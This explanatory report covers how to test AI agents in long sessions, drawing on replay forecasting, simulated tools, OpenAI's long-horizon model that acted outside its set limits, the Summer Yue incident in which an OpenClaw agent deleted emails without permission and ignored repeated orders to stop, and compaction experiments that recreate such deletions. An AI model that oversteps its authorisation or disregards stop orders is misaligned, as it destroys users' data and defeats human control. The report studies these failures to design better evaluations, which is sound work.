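Williams and colleagues report no conversation lengths, in tokens or in turns, but their exclusions suggest that very long inputs were rare. They left out conversations with file attachments, and few chats become very long without them. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic from other companies' products, and the coding agent Codex, whose sessions can contain hundreds of tool calls. The forecasts are therefore good evidence about ordinary chat but almost none about inputs near a million tokens.

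The method also regenerates only one answer, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the forecasts much, but it may matter more for agent sessions than for chat. If the mail agent's company replayed a session that had already been compacted, the new model would receive the old model's summary. When that summary contains the deletion rule, the replay can't show whether the new model would have left it out. To test this, the company could start some replays just before a compaction, let the new model write the summary, and check whether it includes the rule.

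An unreleased model tested as an agent must not send or delete anything real, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate its tools. They used about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI employees, and gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. A grader then saw the real ending and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

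When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions in this way, it misbehaved at close to the real rates. This is the study's most relevant result for long inputs, though the study again gives no session lengths. The mail agent is probably easier to simulate than Codex. A copy of the mailbox can return exact results for every search and record every deletion, so the company would need a model only to imitate the people who write back.

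### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were also correct about which of two models would misbehave more often in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

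This result is surprisingly good given that the conversations are two to three years old, but they are short. About 67 per cent contain no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting. In the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long sessions with tools. Until somebody publishes one, outside testers can use this method to check how a model behaves in a brief chat, but hardly how it behaves after 2,000 emails.

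### What OpenAI says about long sessions

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, the model might mention a crisis line when a user first speaks of suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent such a weakness. But OpenAI didn't say how many messages it takes for the safeguards to weaken or how often this happens.

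OpenAI measured the May 2026 improvements in long conversations on internal tests that imitate high-risk situations, and it does not give the starting rates. The 50 per cent rise in safe answers for suicide and self-harm could be from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90 per cent, which would leave users facing very different risks. The update also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system can use in later conversations. These averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Unlike ordinary compaction, they come from a model that selects information specifically for its relevance to safety.

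The most direct evidence about long agent sessions is in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to a model that works alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The model sometimes acted outside the limits set for it, in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that progress on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

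OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, and that training them specifically for this helped. It also found that each step of a session can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so it added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. A test suite that grades single actions would miss such sequences. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match both the kind and the length of sessions in real use.

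Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Such regression tests check whether known faults have come back, but they reveal little about faults that have not yet occurred. The account also omits the number of sessions, the failure rate and the lengths in tokens. Since the model was both more persistent and longer-running than its predecessors, outsiders cannot tell how much of the misbehavior came from length itself.

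### Summer Yue's inbox

One public case closely resembles the mail agent. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described letting the open-source agent OpenClaw work on her email (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small "toy" inbox, but on her much larger real inbox the agent began deleting emails.

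Yue's screenshots show that she sent the agent four messages in three minutes, first asking what it was doing and finally ordering it in capitals to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer running it and ended its processes. According to its later account, the agent had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Yue said in a follow-up, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had become overconfident because the arrangement had worked on a toy inbox "for weeks".

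Yue says the large inbox triggered a compaction, which lost her instruction. This fits how the product works. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the agent compacts long sessions automatically and, by default, doesn't tell the user. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the instruction only in the chat, whereas notes in the agent's memory file survive a compaction.

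Other details fit Yue's account less well. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that when Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is weak evidence against her account, because her question may have reminded it and models often explain their earlier actions unreliably. Yue also said that she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed some. A leftover one could have conflicted with her rule. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop, unless it didn't read them until it had finished.

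The toy inbox and the real one differed in size, content and perhaps other ways, so the incident alone can't show which difference mattered.

### The same accident in a hundred test sessions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation in 100 sessions. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, with almost the same words of caution that Yue had used. Each session went through a compaction once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message such as "continue" then told the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

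| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After it, rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After it, rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| After it, user repeats the rule | 100 | 13 |

The agent deleted mail in 37 per cent of sessions where the summary dropped the rule and in 8 per cent of those where the summary kept it. This suggests that Yue's explanation is plausible. *Governance Decay* (2026) found a similar difference in other tasks, with violations in 38 per cent of episodes that lost a rule and in none that kept it.

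Even when the user repeated the rule straight after the compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. An oracle that only checks whether the summary contains the rule would miss that change. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the scripted message, so they may amount to fewer than 100 independent tests.

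The scripted message matters because real agents receive many messages that no person wrote. In the OpenClaw sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) collected, an average session had 10.7 input messages, and only 3.3 of them came from the user. Software generated the rest, including regular prompts to continue, and it can give them the same label as the user's messages. The mail agent's oracle must therefore check who wrote an approval before it accepts a deletion.

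### The test that would have shown it

The mail agent's list of factors includes compaction, and Yue's weeks of success all came without it. If she used the toy inbox once a day for three weeks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent, and that limit would apply only to small inboxes. More days on the toy inbox would have lowered the limit but provided no evidence about the large inbox.

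Testing the missing level would have been cheap. If an agent deletes mail in 30 per cent of sessions after a compaction, as in the experiment, nine such sessions have a 96 per cent chance of showing at least one failure. Reading their inputs once, at 100,000 tokens per session, costs about $7 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. A pairwise suite for the eight factors includes at least eight sessions with a compaction, because each of the two levels that involve a compaction must be paired with each of the four positions of the rule. In some of these sessions the rule comes after the compaction and can't be lost, so the tester would still want to repeat the other sessions.

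Yue didn't need a large inbox to try it, since OpenClaw has a command that forces a compaction in any chat. But forcing one in a short session might have falsely reassured her. In one of the settings Wang and colleagues tested, summaries kept about 90 per cent of such rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew towards 100,000. A test suite that varies only compaction or only length can therefore underestimate the failure rate.

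An ordinary test of ability would probably not have revealed the problem either. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that models with million-token context windows scored almost the same on their tasks when the researchers forced compactions, even though about one rule in three, on average, was missing after the first compaction. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Because summaries preserve the task well, an agent can still look competent after losing the instructions that restrict it.

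Developers can also change the product. Wang and colleagues built a program that extracts the user's rules and adds them to every summary. It preserved more than 90 per cent of the rules, while the ordinary methods they tested preserved an average of 17 per cent. A tester would then have to look for rules the program fails to recognise, such as a limit the user states only indirectly.

### What incident reports leave out

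Yue's case became known because she works on AI safety and wrote about it in public. Fortune (2026) made her job part of the story, noting that even a director at Meta was having difficulty with AI agents. Most people who lose some newsletters never find out, and reporters rarely cover those who do. Nobody has counted how many OpenClaw users ran the agent on large inboxes without trouble, so the case can't be used to estimate a failure rate. It does show that this kind of failure can happen in real use, and it suggests a factor to test.

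Incident databases have the same selection bias. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one press report about the case, and its editors created the entry in June, almost four months after the event. It attributes the explanation to Yue and adds no logs. Testers can search such a database for factors they have overlooked, but the number of entries about long sessions depends on what journalists notice.

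### How common long sessions are

Records of ordinary use avoid that selection, and some are public. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published data on 4,265 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, from 43 developers in their own circle. Half of the sessions contained a single request. Only 9.7 per cent included any compactions, but those averaged 3.7 each, and the top 1 per cent had 33 or more. The data omits the text of the messages to protect the users, so nobody can use it to check whether the agents followed their instructions.

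Long inputs look much more common if one counts an agent's steps instead of its sessions. In Claude Code, the average step reread about 194,000 tokens of earlier context, and 1% of steps, or about 1,400, reread more than 918,000, close to the limit of a million-token window. A tester can't treat these as 1,400 separate tests, because a few very long sessions may account for most of them and steps from the same session are far from independent.

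OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies with millions of users must have many more such sessions in their logs. A company could stratify its replays by length to make sure it tests enough long sessions. If it tested the next action at one stopping point in each of 3,000 sessions longer than 500,000 tokens, each from a different user, and found no failures, it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate at such points is below 0.1 per cent. Processing the inputs would cost at most $24,000 at public prices. Outsiders can't run this test because the sessions are private, and the published replay results aren't broken down by length.
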